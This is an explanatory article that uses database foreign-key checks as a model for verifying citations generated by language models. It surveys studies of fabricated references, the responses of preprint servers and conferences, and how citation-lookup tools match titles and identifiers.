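# Checking that cited sources exist: what foreign-key checks can and cannot show about language model output

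## What does a foreign-key check guarantee?

A foreign-key check is a test that a database runs when one record points to another. If the second record does not exist, the database refuses the change. Programmers can apply the same idea to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often refer to things outside their own text, such as papers, web links, document numbers from a company's files, and identifiers for calls to other software. Some of these references are to things that don't exist, because the model made them up. A checking program can look up each reference in a list of real items and flag any that are missing.

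Passing such a test shows only that the cited source exists. The citation may still lead to a different paper from the one described, or to the right paper when that paper doesn't support the sentence citing it. Even a sentence that the paper supports can be false. Here a *reference* means any pointer of this kind, its *target* is the thing it points to, and a *register* is the list of valid targets. An *existence check* tests whether the register contains the target, an *identity check* tests whether the target found is the one described, and a *support check* tests whether its content backs the claim. These are separate findings, and none of them establishes that the claim is true.

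### Customers and orders

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table records one thing, and each column holds one kind of detail about it. A shop might keep a table of customers:

| customer_id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Brandt | Leeds |
| 2 | Omar Haddad | Hull |
| 3 | Ines Moreau | Leeds |

and a table of orders:

| order_id | customer_id | item |
|---|---|---|
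| 101 | 2 | desk lamp |
| 102 | 1 | kettle |
| 103 | 2 | bookshelf |

In the customers table, customer_id is the *primary key*. Its value is never empty and never repeats, so it identifies exactly one row. In the orders table, the same column is a *foreign key*. It holds only the customer's number, so to find the name behind order 102, you have to look up customer 1 in the customers table. Customers is the parent table and orders is the child.

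E. F. Codd's *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970), the paper that founded relational databases, uses both terms. It defines a foreign key as a column, or combination of columns, that is not the primary key of its own table but whose values are all primary-key values of some table. That table may be the same one, as when each row of a family tree names its parent row. Codd's example was a table of shipments in which supplier, part and project were each a foreign key.

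The rule that current databases enforce goes by the name of *referential integrity*. Every non-empty foreign-key value in the child table must equal some key value in the parent table. In symbols:

∀ o ∈ orders: o.customer_id is empty ∨ ∃ c ∈ customers: c.customer_id = o.customer_id

C. J. Date, who wrote a standard database textbook, stated the rule more briefly in BRCommunity's *Integrity Constraints (Part 3)* (2001): for every shipment there must exist a supplier with the same supplier number. His version has no clause for empty values, which is an important difference.

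The formula requires at least one match, but in practice a value that passes the check matches exactly one row. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, accepts a foreign key only if the columns it points to are a primary key or are otherwise unique, according to the *Constraints* chapter of its manual.

### When a change would break the rule

If a clerk enters an order for customer 7 and the customers table has no row with that number, the database rejects the insertion and leaves the orders table unchanged. PostgreSQL's tutorial *Foreign Keys* has a similar example, in which a table of weather readings points to a table of cities. Adding a reading for Berkeley produces an error with the detail that the key "is not present in table" cities. The error shows only that the cities table has no row for Berkeley, which is a real city.

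A programmer could get a similar effect by looking up the city before inserting the reading. One problem is that another user may delete the city between the two steps. A foreign key declared in the database constrains both tables for as long as the declaration stands, so it also applies to deletions.

If the shop deleted Omar Haddad from customers, orders 101 and 103 would point to a customer who no longer exists. The designer chooses in advance how the database handles this. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, NO ACTION, the deletion usually ends in an error, and the stricter RESTRICT forbids it outright. CASCADE deletes the two orders along with the customer. SET NULL keeps the orders and empties their customer_id, while SET DEFAULT fills in a default value that must also satisfy the foreign-key rule. The manual recommends choosing according to what the rows represent. The lines of an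 order can reasonably be deleted with the order, but it would be odd to delete them because somebody removed a product from the catalogue. All of these settings preserve referential integrity, but they leave very different records, and after a CASCADE nothing in the two tables shows that Omar ever bought a lamp.

A database can also delay the check until the end of a transaction, which is a group of changes that succeed or fail as a whole. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* distinguishes immediate checks, which run at the end of each statement, from deferred checks, which run only when the transaction commits. With a deferred check, a program can enter an order for customer 4 before it enters customer 4, as long as both are in the database when the transaction commits.

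Date disliked deferred checking. In BRCommunity's *Constraints and Predicates* (2001), he imagined a rule that supplier S1 and part P1 must always be in the same city. If two updates move them from London to Paris and the check is deferred, a query run between the updates will find them in different cities, breaking the rule. Date wanted a single statement to make both changes at once, so that there would be no intermediate state to query. Codd had been more relaxed about temporary inconsistency. One of the schemes he described logs an inconsistency and notifies somebody if it persists, and another runs the whole check as a batch once a day or less often. Under such schemes, a bad reference can stay in the data for hours before anything is done about it.

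### References that pass without a lookup

An order with an empty customer_id satisfies the rule. Designers often want this, because a cash sale has no customer on file and the top row of a family tree has no parent. But a clerk who cannot find a customer's number can also leave the field blank, and the database then accepts the order without checking the customers table.

Keys that span several columns have a less obvious version of the same gap. Suppose the shop opens a second branch and each branch numbers its own customers. The primary key now takes two columns, branch and customer number, and an order must match both in the same row. An order for (Hull, 9999) fails if Hull has no such customer. An order for (empty, 9999) goes through, even if no branch has ever had a customer 9999. The default in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, is a matching method called MATCH SIMPLE,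 under which one empty column exempts the whole key. For a foreign key with values f₁ … fₙ and a parent key k₁ … kₙ, the two main methods come to this:

- MATCH SIMPLE: at least one fᵢ is empty, or some parent row has k₁ = f₁, …, kₙ = fₙ.
- MATCH FULL: every fᵢ is empty, or none is and some parent row has k₁ = f₁, …, kₙ = fₙ.

MATCH FULL rejects the order for (empty, 9999) but still accepts a key whose columns are all empty. To close both gaps, the designer has to declare the foreign-key columns NOT NULL, which prevents empty values. Cockroach Labs, which makes another SQL database, gives the same advice. It warns that empty values can degrade referential integrity because the system never compares a key containing one with the parent table. PostgreSQL also lets a designer mark a foreign key as NOT ENFORCED, in which case the declaration documents a rule that the database does not apply.

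When the database never looks for a match, the result looks the same as when it finds one. The row is in the table and no error appears. Anyone who audits references therefore needs a separate outcome, *not checked*, for lookups that did not take place.

### The wrong customer

Suppose Ada Brandt buys a desk fan and the clerk types 2 instead of 1 as the customer number. The database stores the order under Omar Haddad and, if the shop bills from these tables, Omar gets the invoice. The check has worked correctly, because it requires only that the value 2 exist in customers. A stricter matching method or a NOT NULL declaration would not prevent this error.

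A designer can catch some of these slips by requiring the clerk to type the customer's name as well as the number, and using the pair as the foreign key. Then (2, Ada Brandt) matches no row, and the database rejects it. This identity check works because a typing slip rarely changes both fields to those of another customer. But if a clerk picks the wrong customer from a drop-down list, the number and name match each other, and the database still accepts the order.

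Date generalised the point in *The Question of Meaning* (BRCommunity, 2001). A row in a table of suppliers asserts a fact, for instance that there is a supplier S6 named Smith, with status 50, located in Rome. The database software cannot find out whether this supplier exists. It can only test the row against *integrity constraints*, which are rules declared by the designer, such as that a status must lie between 0 and 100 or that no two suppliers may share a number. If the row breaks none of them, the software accepts it and treats it as a fact from then on. Date regarded the constraints taken together as an approximation to what the table means, the part of the meaning that a machine can test. In a later textbook chapter, *Constraints and Predicates* (O'Reilly), he distinguished two obstacles. The first is that the software does not understand what it means for a supplier to be "located"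 somewhere, because that depends on how people read the table. The second is that even a system that did understand this could not tell whether the user's entry was true.

Date (2019), in *More on Consistency*, defined a database as consistent if it conforms to all stated constraints. He thought consistency was crucial, and compared an inconsistent database to a logical system that contains a contradiction. If the constraints are correct rules of the business, a violation proves that something in the tables is false or missing. But consistency doesn't prove that the data are correct and complete, since a table can be consistent even if every order in it belongs to the wrong customer.

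A failed lookup can mean either that the reference is bad or that the list is incomplete. Codd described a similar ambiguity in 1970, using a database with a rule that a supplier supplies a department only if it supplies some project to which that department belongs. A user enters the fact that supplier 2 supplies department 5, but no such project is on record. The entry may be a mistake, or it may be correct and the user has not yet entered the project. Codd noted that the system normally cannot determine which "without interrogating its environment", which may mean asking the user.

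### When absence proves non-existence

The *closed-world assumption*, that whatever a database does not imply is false, removes the second possibility. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline's flight database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, people conclude that the flight does not connect those cities, although no entry records this. Under the alternative, the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry leaves the question undecided.

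Reiter showed the difference with a table of four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students. The table records that a and b teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, we cannot prove that any teacher does not teach B, because nothing in the table rules out that c and d teach B as well. To get the natural answer, that c and d do not teach B, we must either list all the negative facts, which usually far outnumber the positive ones, or assume that the table is complete. Reiter noted that this assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented" and would not be legitimate if anyone were unsure whether a teaches student C.

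The closed-world assumption can even produce contradictions. If a database records that one of two statements is true but not which one, it implies neither statement on its own. A reader who makes the assumption then concludes that both are false, which contradicts the record. A plain list of positive entries can't produce this contradiction, and the only concern is whether the list is complete.

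The customers table is complete because the shop creates a customer number by adding a row, so a number missing from the table belongs to no customer. Berkeley, however, existed before the table of cities did, and whoever compiled that table left it out by mistake or by choice. Absence from a *closed register* like the customers table proves non-existence, while absence from an *open register* like the table of cities is only evidence of it. The database rejects the row in both cases, so how much a rejection reveals about the world depends on who compiled the parent table and how.

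### How a language model comes to invent a citation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software around it picks one of the likelier candidates. For a context c and a citation made up of the tokens t₁ … tₙ, the probability of the whole string is a product of such steps:

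P(t₁ … tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

No factor in this product represents whether the work exists. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts a vast body of text well. That text includes reference lists, so the model learns their regularities, such as which surnames appear in which fields, how titles in a given journal are usually worded, and how volume numbers rise with the years. The parameters contain no table of published works that anyone could query by key.

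A famous work such as Codd's 1970 paper appears in so many reference lists that, once a model has written the author's name and the year, one title is much more probable than any other, and the journal and page numbers follow. For an obscure work, or a request that no existing work satisfies, the probability is spread over many plausible continuations. For example, if a user asks for a study of memory in nurses who work night shifts, the model may write a surname common in sleep research, then a title in the style of the field, then a suitable journal and a volume number that fits the year. Each choice is reasonable given the ones before it, but the resulting citation may not match any published work. This is a *fabricated citation*. If its parts come from real works, such as a real title with the wrong author's name, it is a *chimeric reference*.

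A citation has several fields, and a model can get any of them wrong. If a model had an 80 percent chance of getting each of five fields right, and the errors were independent, all five would be right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real errors are not independent, since a model that has the title exactly right has probably memorised the rest as well. Requests for a fixed number of sources increase the risk of error. If a model has written three entries in a numbered list of five references, the most likely continuation is a fourth, whether or not a fourth work exists.

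Many current systems can search the web before they answer. If a model's input contains a genuine bibliographic record, the model will mostly copy it, which is far more reliable than recall. But the model still generates the copy token by token, as it does a recalled reference, and the finished answer often does not show which references came from a search and which from the parameters alone.

### The same check on model output

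A sentence with a citation corresponds to a child row, the citation to the foreign-key value, and the list of real works to the parent table. Citing an invented paper is like entering an order for customer 7 when the customer table has no customer 7. Although the match is close, a citation check doesn't carry the same guarantee as the database's check, because several of the conditions behind that guarantee are missing.

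Nothing stops a model from writing a reference to a source that doesn't exist. The lookup happens afterwards, if somebody has built one, much like Codd's daily batch. In its discussion of other constraints, the PostgreSQL manual contrasts a one-time check at insertion with a "continuously-maintained consistency guarantee", and a citation checker offers only a one-time check. If a publisher later takes down a cited page, no RESTRICT rule prevents the removal and no CASCADE rule deletes the references to it.

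Citations also make weaker keys than customer numbers do. Many have no identifier, only authors, a title and a year. Together these act as a composite key, but they can be misspelled, so the checker has to judge similarity instead of testing for equality as a database does. Parts of the key are often missing too. A checker that looks up identifiers and skips citations without one has the same gap as MATCH SIMPLE, and readers will assume the skipped citations were verified unless the checker reports them as not checked.

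What a failed lookup shows depends on whether the parent table is complete. A company that asks a model to cite its own numbered documents has a closed register, meaning a complete list of what the model can cite. Nobody has a complete list of everything ever published, so the register for citations in general is open, and a failed lookup leaves Codd's question of whether the reference is bad or the list is incomplete.

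Finally, a foreign key constrains only its own column. The order for the desk lamp also records the item, but the foreign key doesn't constrain that column, so the row would still be valid if the clerk wrote "desk lamp" when Omar had bought a floor lamp. Similarly, checking that a source cited in a model's answer exists does not check the claim that cites it.

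## How common are invented references, and who checks for them?

Some researchers measure invented references by asking a model for sources and looking up what it writes, while others look up the references in published papers. Models working without a search tool have invented anywhere from a fifth to most of the references they gave, but in most archives of papers the invented share is below one percent. The share is lower in papers because authors drop some bad references before they publish, and most of the references in a paper never came from a model.

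### Asking a model for sources

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) report one of the early experiments. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write short literature reviews on 42 topics of the kind first-year students get, such as the purpose of Stonehenge. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. They searched for all 636 cited works in Google Scholar, library catalogues and publishers' sites, and if a work seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal issue where it should have been. They counted a citation as real if its title and authors matched, or nearly matched, those of an actual work, so a wrong journal name was a metadata error, not a fabrication. By this standard, 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated.

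GPT-4 also cited almost twice as many works, so the number of invented references per review fell less steeply, from about 2.9 to 1.8. The invented share dropped from 73 to 18 percent for journal articles but stayed at 70 percent for book chapters, of which there were only 33. Among citations of real works, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's contained errors, mostly in the year, volume or page numbers.

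Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested four later models, again without search. They gave each model 144 questions from six fields under five sets of instructions and collected 17,443 citations. The baseline prompt asked for a paragraph with exactly five citations. One variant required all works to come from a recent span of years, another asked for a survey of a whole field with eight citations, and a third told the model not to claim access to the documents it was trained on. The last variant combined all three demands.

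A program looked up every citation in Crossref, where publishers register the permanent codes called digital object identifiers (DOIs), and in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. It labelled the following percentages as existing:

| Model | Baseline | Recent years | Survey | Non-disclosure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
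| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Even the best result, 47.5 percent, is below half. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Claude Sonnet invented the other 52.5 percent, because the program had three labels. It scored each record it found by

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t, a, y and v measure agreement in title, authors, year and venue on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.85 or more meant existing, a score below 0.60 meant fabricated, and anything in between was unresolved. Across the models and prompts, 36 to 61 percent of citations were unresolved.

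That middle band includes very different cases. A chimeric reference with a real title, year and journal but invented authors scores 0.80 (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05). So does a careless citation of a real paper with the right title and authors but a badly wrong year and journal (0.60 + 0.20). When Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 unresolved citations by hand, they found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, and could not determine whether the other 15 existed. If those proportions hold for Claude Sonnet's best condition, about 52 percent of its citations in that condition were real and about 33 percent were invented.

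Requiring recent publication years lowered the share of citations that existed more than any other single demand. GPT-4o's share fell from 23.5 to 1.9 percent, although almost none of its citations broke the date rule. A model can easily write a recent year, but it has trouble recalling a recent paper if few reference lists in its training data contain it. A program that checked only the format and dates would have passed nearly every citation.

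All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. There is much less evidence on how often systems with a search tool invent references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, took 50 references each from Consensus and Undermind, two services that retrieve academic papers and have a model write an answer from them. A checking tool matched 93 of the 100 references and flagged the other seven. Tay checked those seven by hand and found that all were real works with faulty records, such as a missing DOI. He called the test small and informal, and finding no invented references among 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

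Besides retrieving records, services of this kind appear to run ordinary code that compares each citation in the draft with those records and rejects any that are not among them. In a 2024 comparison that Tay cites, the specialised services Elicit and SciSpace invented essentially no references, unlike Perplexity and Bing, which also searched the web. So Tay's result probably doesn't carry over to a general chatbot with a search tool.

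### Counting inventions in the archives

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a separate group, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three of the archives hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv for biology; and SSRN for the social sciences and law. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

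Their program extracted the title from each reference and compared it with the titles in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found no match for 4.9 percent of references. Many of these were news articles, websites and similar sources, so a language model filtered out references that were probably not academic, reducing the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. Extracting the titles again, more carefully, reduced it to 1.54 percent. The program then looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted any with a clearly matching record or consistent signs that several papers had cited a work with that title.

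Some references still had no match, but that had also been true before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Old unmatched references come from garbled formatting and from real works that the databases lack. Their share was fairly steady until the end of 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues attributed only the rise to language models. They estimated it with a regression, but the idea is a subtraction:

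invented references in a month ≈ N × (u − u₀)

Here N is the number of references in that month's papers, u is the share without a match, and u₀ is the share that went unmatched before 2023. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Archive | Excess share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
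| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trend continued to December, they arrived at 146,932 invented references for 2025.

This rate describes a population of references and can't show whether any particular one is invented. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references went unmatched before 2023 and that 14 do now. Then about 4 in every 1,000 are probably invented, but the method can't identify which 4 of the 14 they are. Calling any one of the 14 fabricated would more likely be wrong than right.

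The subtraction also assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. Some evidence points to language models, since arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds across individual papers. But the method also misses some invented references. It compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. An invented title can also pass the Google Scholar step once several papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound.

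They found that invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references have no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half have no match rose by only 0.1. A typical affected paper therefore has one or two bad entries in an otherwise normal reference list, and a reader is unlikely to notice them.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University tried to identify individual fabricated references in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they verified 97.1 million references in 2.5 million PubMed Central papers dated January 2023 to February 2026. They compared each citation with the record its identifier pointed to. If the two disagreed and further filters did not explain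 why, they searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted the reference as fabricated only if none of the four had the work.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Of the 2,810 papers, 2,564 had only one or two, but in a 2025 article on a form of urinary surgery, 60 percent of the 30 references checked were invented. The invented references fitted the article's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91 percent, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be real works.

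The steep rise began in 2024, about when papers written with the new chatbots would have got through peer review. Topaz and colleagues noted that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may also have become more active, and that changes in which journals the archive indexes could have contributed.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their figures differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' sample has just over 50 references per paper, so their 0.27 percent comes to roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025. Error in the subtraction may explain part of the gap, but the *Lancet* audit also tested only references that came with an identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include a reference to one only if the citation carried another work's identifier. Invented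 references without an identifier went unchecked, as a partly null foreign key does under MATCH SIMPLE, so the *Lancet* count is probably far too low.

### Conferences checked by hand

In smaller collections, people can confirm each case. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. Software flagged references whose titles it could not find, and the researchers then searched for those works by hand. They confirmed invented references in 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP in late 2025, 3.7 percent of papers had at least one. This is again a lower bound, partly because the software mainly checked references to arXiv and the conferences' own archive.

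Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, did the same for research on computing education, with papers going back to 2021. They confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. They found none in earlier papers, which makes ordinary human carelessness an unlikely explanation. Thirteen of the references matched no publication. The other 17 combined a real title with wrong details, always including at least some invented authors, so a program that compares only titles would have passed them. The proportion of such chimeric references may be lower elsewhere, since about half of the candidates that Denny and colleagues examined had authors who did not match the record.

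*Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that a researcher named Cabanac found a citation of what looked like his own work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the citation placed it in *Nature*, with a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. *Nature*'s analysis suggested that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid references generated by AI. Grounded AI, which worked with *Nature* on the analysis, sells screening tools to publishers.

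### Moderators, reviewers and penalties

Authors are in the best position to check their references, but many don't. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent said they paste in ready-made bibliography entries without checking them.

Volunteer moderators at arXiv look over submissions before they appear, but nobody expects them to check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers, so moderators do stop a disproportionate number of invented references. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references get past moderators.

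In May 2026, after the period they studied, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, according to a post on X by Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section. After the ban, arXiv would take their work only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted it. Dietterich's examples of such evidence, which 404 Media quoted, include hallucinated references and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

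Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a more flexible practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year suspension. Some must then submit peer-reviewed work, but typically only three times. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints.

Experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier (Gault, 2026). At 30 references per paper, the average in Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data, that is about 1.2 million references a month. In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month to relieve its moderators, but it still received 42,000 new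 papers that month, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

In 2026, reviewers for ACL, one of the conferences in Sakai and colleagues' study, noticed many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. During final checks, the organisers found the same fault in over 100 accepted papers and rejected those too. Software had flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed each case by hand. ACL later decided that their authors must go through the normal resubmission process. Its rule applies whether a person or a model made up the reference, so the organisers did not have to prove that anyone had used AI.

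Other conferences have been less decisive. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, cites an independent analysis that found at least 53 accepted papers with invented references at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference's board said it was monitoring developments.

In a paper from the same ACL conference, Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties. They would rather give authors checking tools before submission and let them correct mistakes afterwards. They found a Google Scholar entry for a supposed ACL 2024 paper that does not exist, and other papers cite it. An author who copied that entry would have an invented reference without having used a model. Dietterich said that if authors have not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Sakai and colleagues, writing in January, before arXiv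 announced its ban, were milder, arguing that reviewers had accepted the papers in their study for their substance. They did concede that the authors cannot have consulted the original source, which is the safest inference from an invented reference. One bad entry in a list of forty is weak evidence about whether the paper's own results are sound.

Peer review at journals does not catch much more. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. ACM, the computing society that publishes much of the work Denny and colleagues studied, warns that integrity problems caused by authors' use of AI may lead to retraction. Some journals and conferences in that field now list fabricated references as grounds for rejection without review. Tay notes that Springer Nature has already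 retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automated checks before peer review and to screen what they have already published.

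## How is a citation looked up, and why is a valid identifier not enough?

To check references before peer review, a publisher needs a program that searches bibliographic databases for each cited work and compares the record it finds with the citation. If the citation has an identifier, such as a DOI, the program can go directly to one record, much as a database follows a key. But that record may describe a different paper, because language models often attach real identifiers to invented papers. A useful check therefore also compares titles, though some invented references still pass.

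### Registers of published work

A DOI consists of a prefix, which belongs to the organisation that registered it, and a suffix, which that organisation chose. The DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* gives the example 10.1000/182. Resolving a DOI means looking it up in the Handle System, a general service for long-lasting identifiers, which returns the object's current address. According to the DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, each DOI identifies only one thing, and the system never issues the same DOI twice. A DOI therefore works as a primary key.

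Several agencies register DOIs, including Crossref, DataCite and mEDRA (Dublin Core, *Digital Object Identifier*). Crossref, the main agency for scholarly publishers, had 186.1 million records on 25 July 2026 (Crossref, *Stats Page*, 2026). About 125 million of these are journal DOIs and 10 million are conference DOIs. The rest include grants, peer reviews and separately registered parts of publications. DataCite registered its 100 millionth DOI in October 2025 (DataCite, 2025). Its DOIs cover datasets, software and many preprints, including those on arXiv. A program that looked up DOIs only in Crossref would report all DataCite DOIs as missing, although the Handle System resolves them.

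A DOI exists only once an agency registers it, just as a customer number exists only once the shop adds a row. The DOI system therefore lists every DOI but not every publication, since many works have no DOI. If a cited DOI does not resolve, the identifier is wrong, but the paper may still exist, because an author can mistype the DOI of a real work.

To search by title, a program needs a database that collects records from many places. The largest is OpenAlex, with more than 477 million works. Semantic Scholar has over 200 million papers, which it gets from publishers, data providers and its own web crawls, according to *About Semantic Scholar*. PubMed is narrower. NCBI, the American centre that runs it, says it contains citations of biomedical articles from life science journals. The archive arXiv holds more than three million papers of its own and gives each a number such as 2303.17651,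 whose first four digits stand for March 2023.

These collections overlap, but even together they are incomplete. Workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing from all of them. Their coverage also changes. OpenAlex (2025) added 190 million works when it rebuilt its system late that year, so a search that found nothing before the rebuild might have succeeded afterward.

The choice of databases limits what a checker can find. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares five checking tools. HalluCiteChecker, from the researchers who checked the ACL conferences, searches local copies of arXiv, the conferences' own archive and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. It has no record of most medical papers, so most of a nurse's real references would look invented. Another tool, Hallucinator, queries at least nine services, including PubMed.

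### Looking up one reference

A complete lookup procedure appeared in November 2026, when İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, re-checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers after withdrawing an earlier result. For each reference, the program goes through these steps:

1. **Extract the reference.** The program reads it from the LaTeX source, the file from which the authors typeset their paper, because text extracted from a PDF often has missing spaces and broken lines. It picks out the title and any DOI or arXiv number. A strict pattern keeps neighbouring text out of the DOI and rejects stubs such as 10.48550/ar.
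2. **Resolve the DOI.** The program looks it up in the Handle System, which covers all the registration agencies. If the DOI exists, the program fetches the title registered for it and compares this with the cited title. A similarity of 85 percent or more verifies the reference, and the lookup ends there. Below 50 percent, the program marks the DOI as belonging to another work. If the DOI does not exist, the program marks it as failed.
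3. **Look up the arXiv number.** The program compares the cited title with both the latest title and that of the first version, since authors sometimes rename their papers. Again, 85 percent is enough.
4. **Search by title.** If neither identifier has confirmed the reference, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex and keeps the best score.
5. **Return one outcome.** There are seven possibilities:

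| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | An identifier or a search leads to the cited work |
| Metadata error | The work exists, but its cited identifier is dead or belongs to another work |
| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to another work, and the cited title does not turn up |
| Partial match | The best title found scores between 50 and 85 percent |
| Grey literature | The reference is to a web page, software, a dataset or something similar |
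| Not found | Every lookup finished, and no title reached 50 percent |
| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry had too little text to search |

A reference is marked "not found" only if every service responds and none of them finds it. If OpenAlex times out and the other searches find nothing, the outcome is "not checked", because OpenAlex might have had the paper. Such failures are common enough to matter. DBLP refused all of İlter's automated requests, and a program that treated refusals as empty results would have counted each one as evidence against a reference.

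The published pseudocode doesn't always distinguish a failed lookup from one that found nothing. It tests for an identifier mismatch and for a partial match before it tests whether a lookup failed. It therefore labels a reference with another paper's DOI as an identifier mismatch even if the title search never finished, although the published definition of a mismatch requires that the search found nothing. Anyone who reuses the procedure could fix this by recording failed lookups alongside the outcome.

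Some metadata errors come from the publisher rather than the author. ACM's website displays codes beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but nobody has registered them, so they never resolve, even when an author copies them correctly.

### Comparing two titles

Titles in reference lists rarely match the registered title character for character. Authors drop hyphens, misspell words and leave out subtitles. The program therefore measures similarity by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, the description of another checking tool, gives the usual formula:

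similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here lev(a, b) is the edit distance, named after Vladimir Levenshtein, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two titles.

One of the references that İlter found to be invented makes a good example. A real paper from 2023 has the title "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback". The reference list of *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) has an entry for "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with GPT-4". The two titles are the same up to the last word, so only "Self-Feedback" and "GPT-4" need comparing:

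- "Self" becomes "GPT" in 4 edits: three replacements and one deletion.
- The hyphen stays.
- "Feedback" becomes "4" in 8 edits: one replacement and seven deletions.

That makes 12 edits. The longer title has 52 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, so the similarity is 1 − 12/52, or about 77 percent, which is a partial match. Some software uses a variant that counts a replacement as two edits and divides by the combined length of the titles. That variant gives 1 − 16/96, or 83 percent, just below the threshold.

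An 85 percent threshold allows up to seven edits in a title of 52 characters. That covers most typing errors, but it can also match a citation to a different paper. For example, the titles of two imaginary surveys, "Large Language Models in Medicine: A Survey" and "Large Language Models in Education: A Survey", are 86 percent similar because changing "Medicine" to "Education" takes only six edits. İlter therefore added a rule that every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title must have a close counterpart in the registered one. "Medicine" has no counterpart in the second title, so the rule blocks the match.

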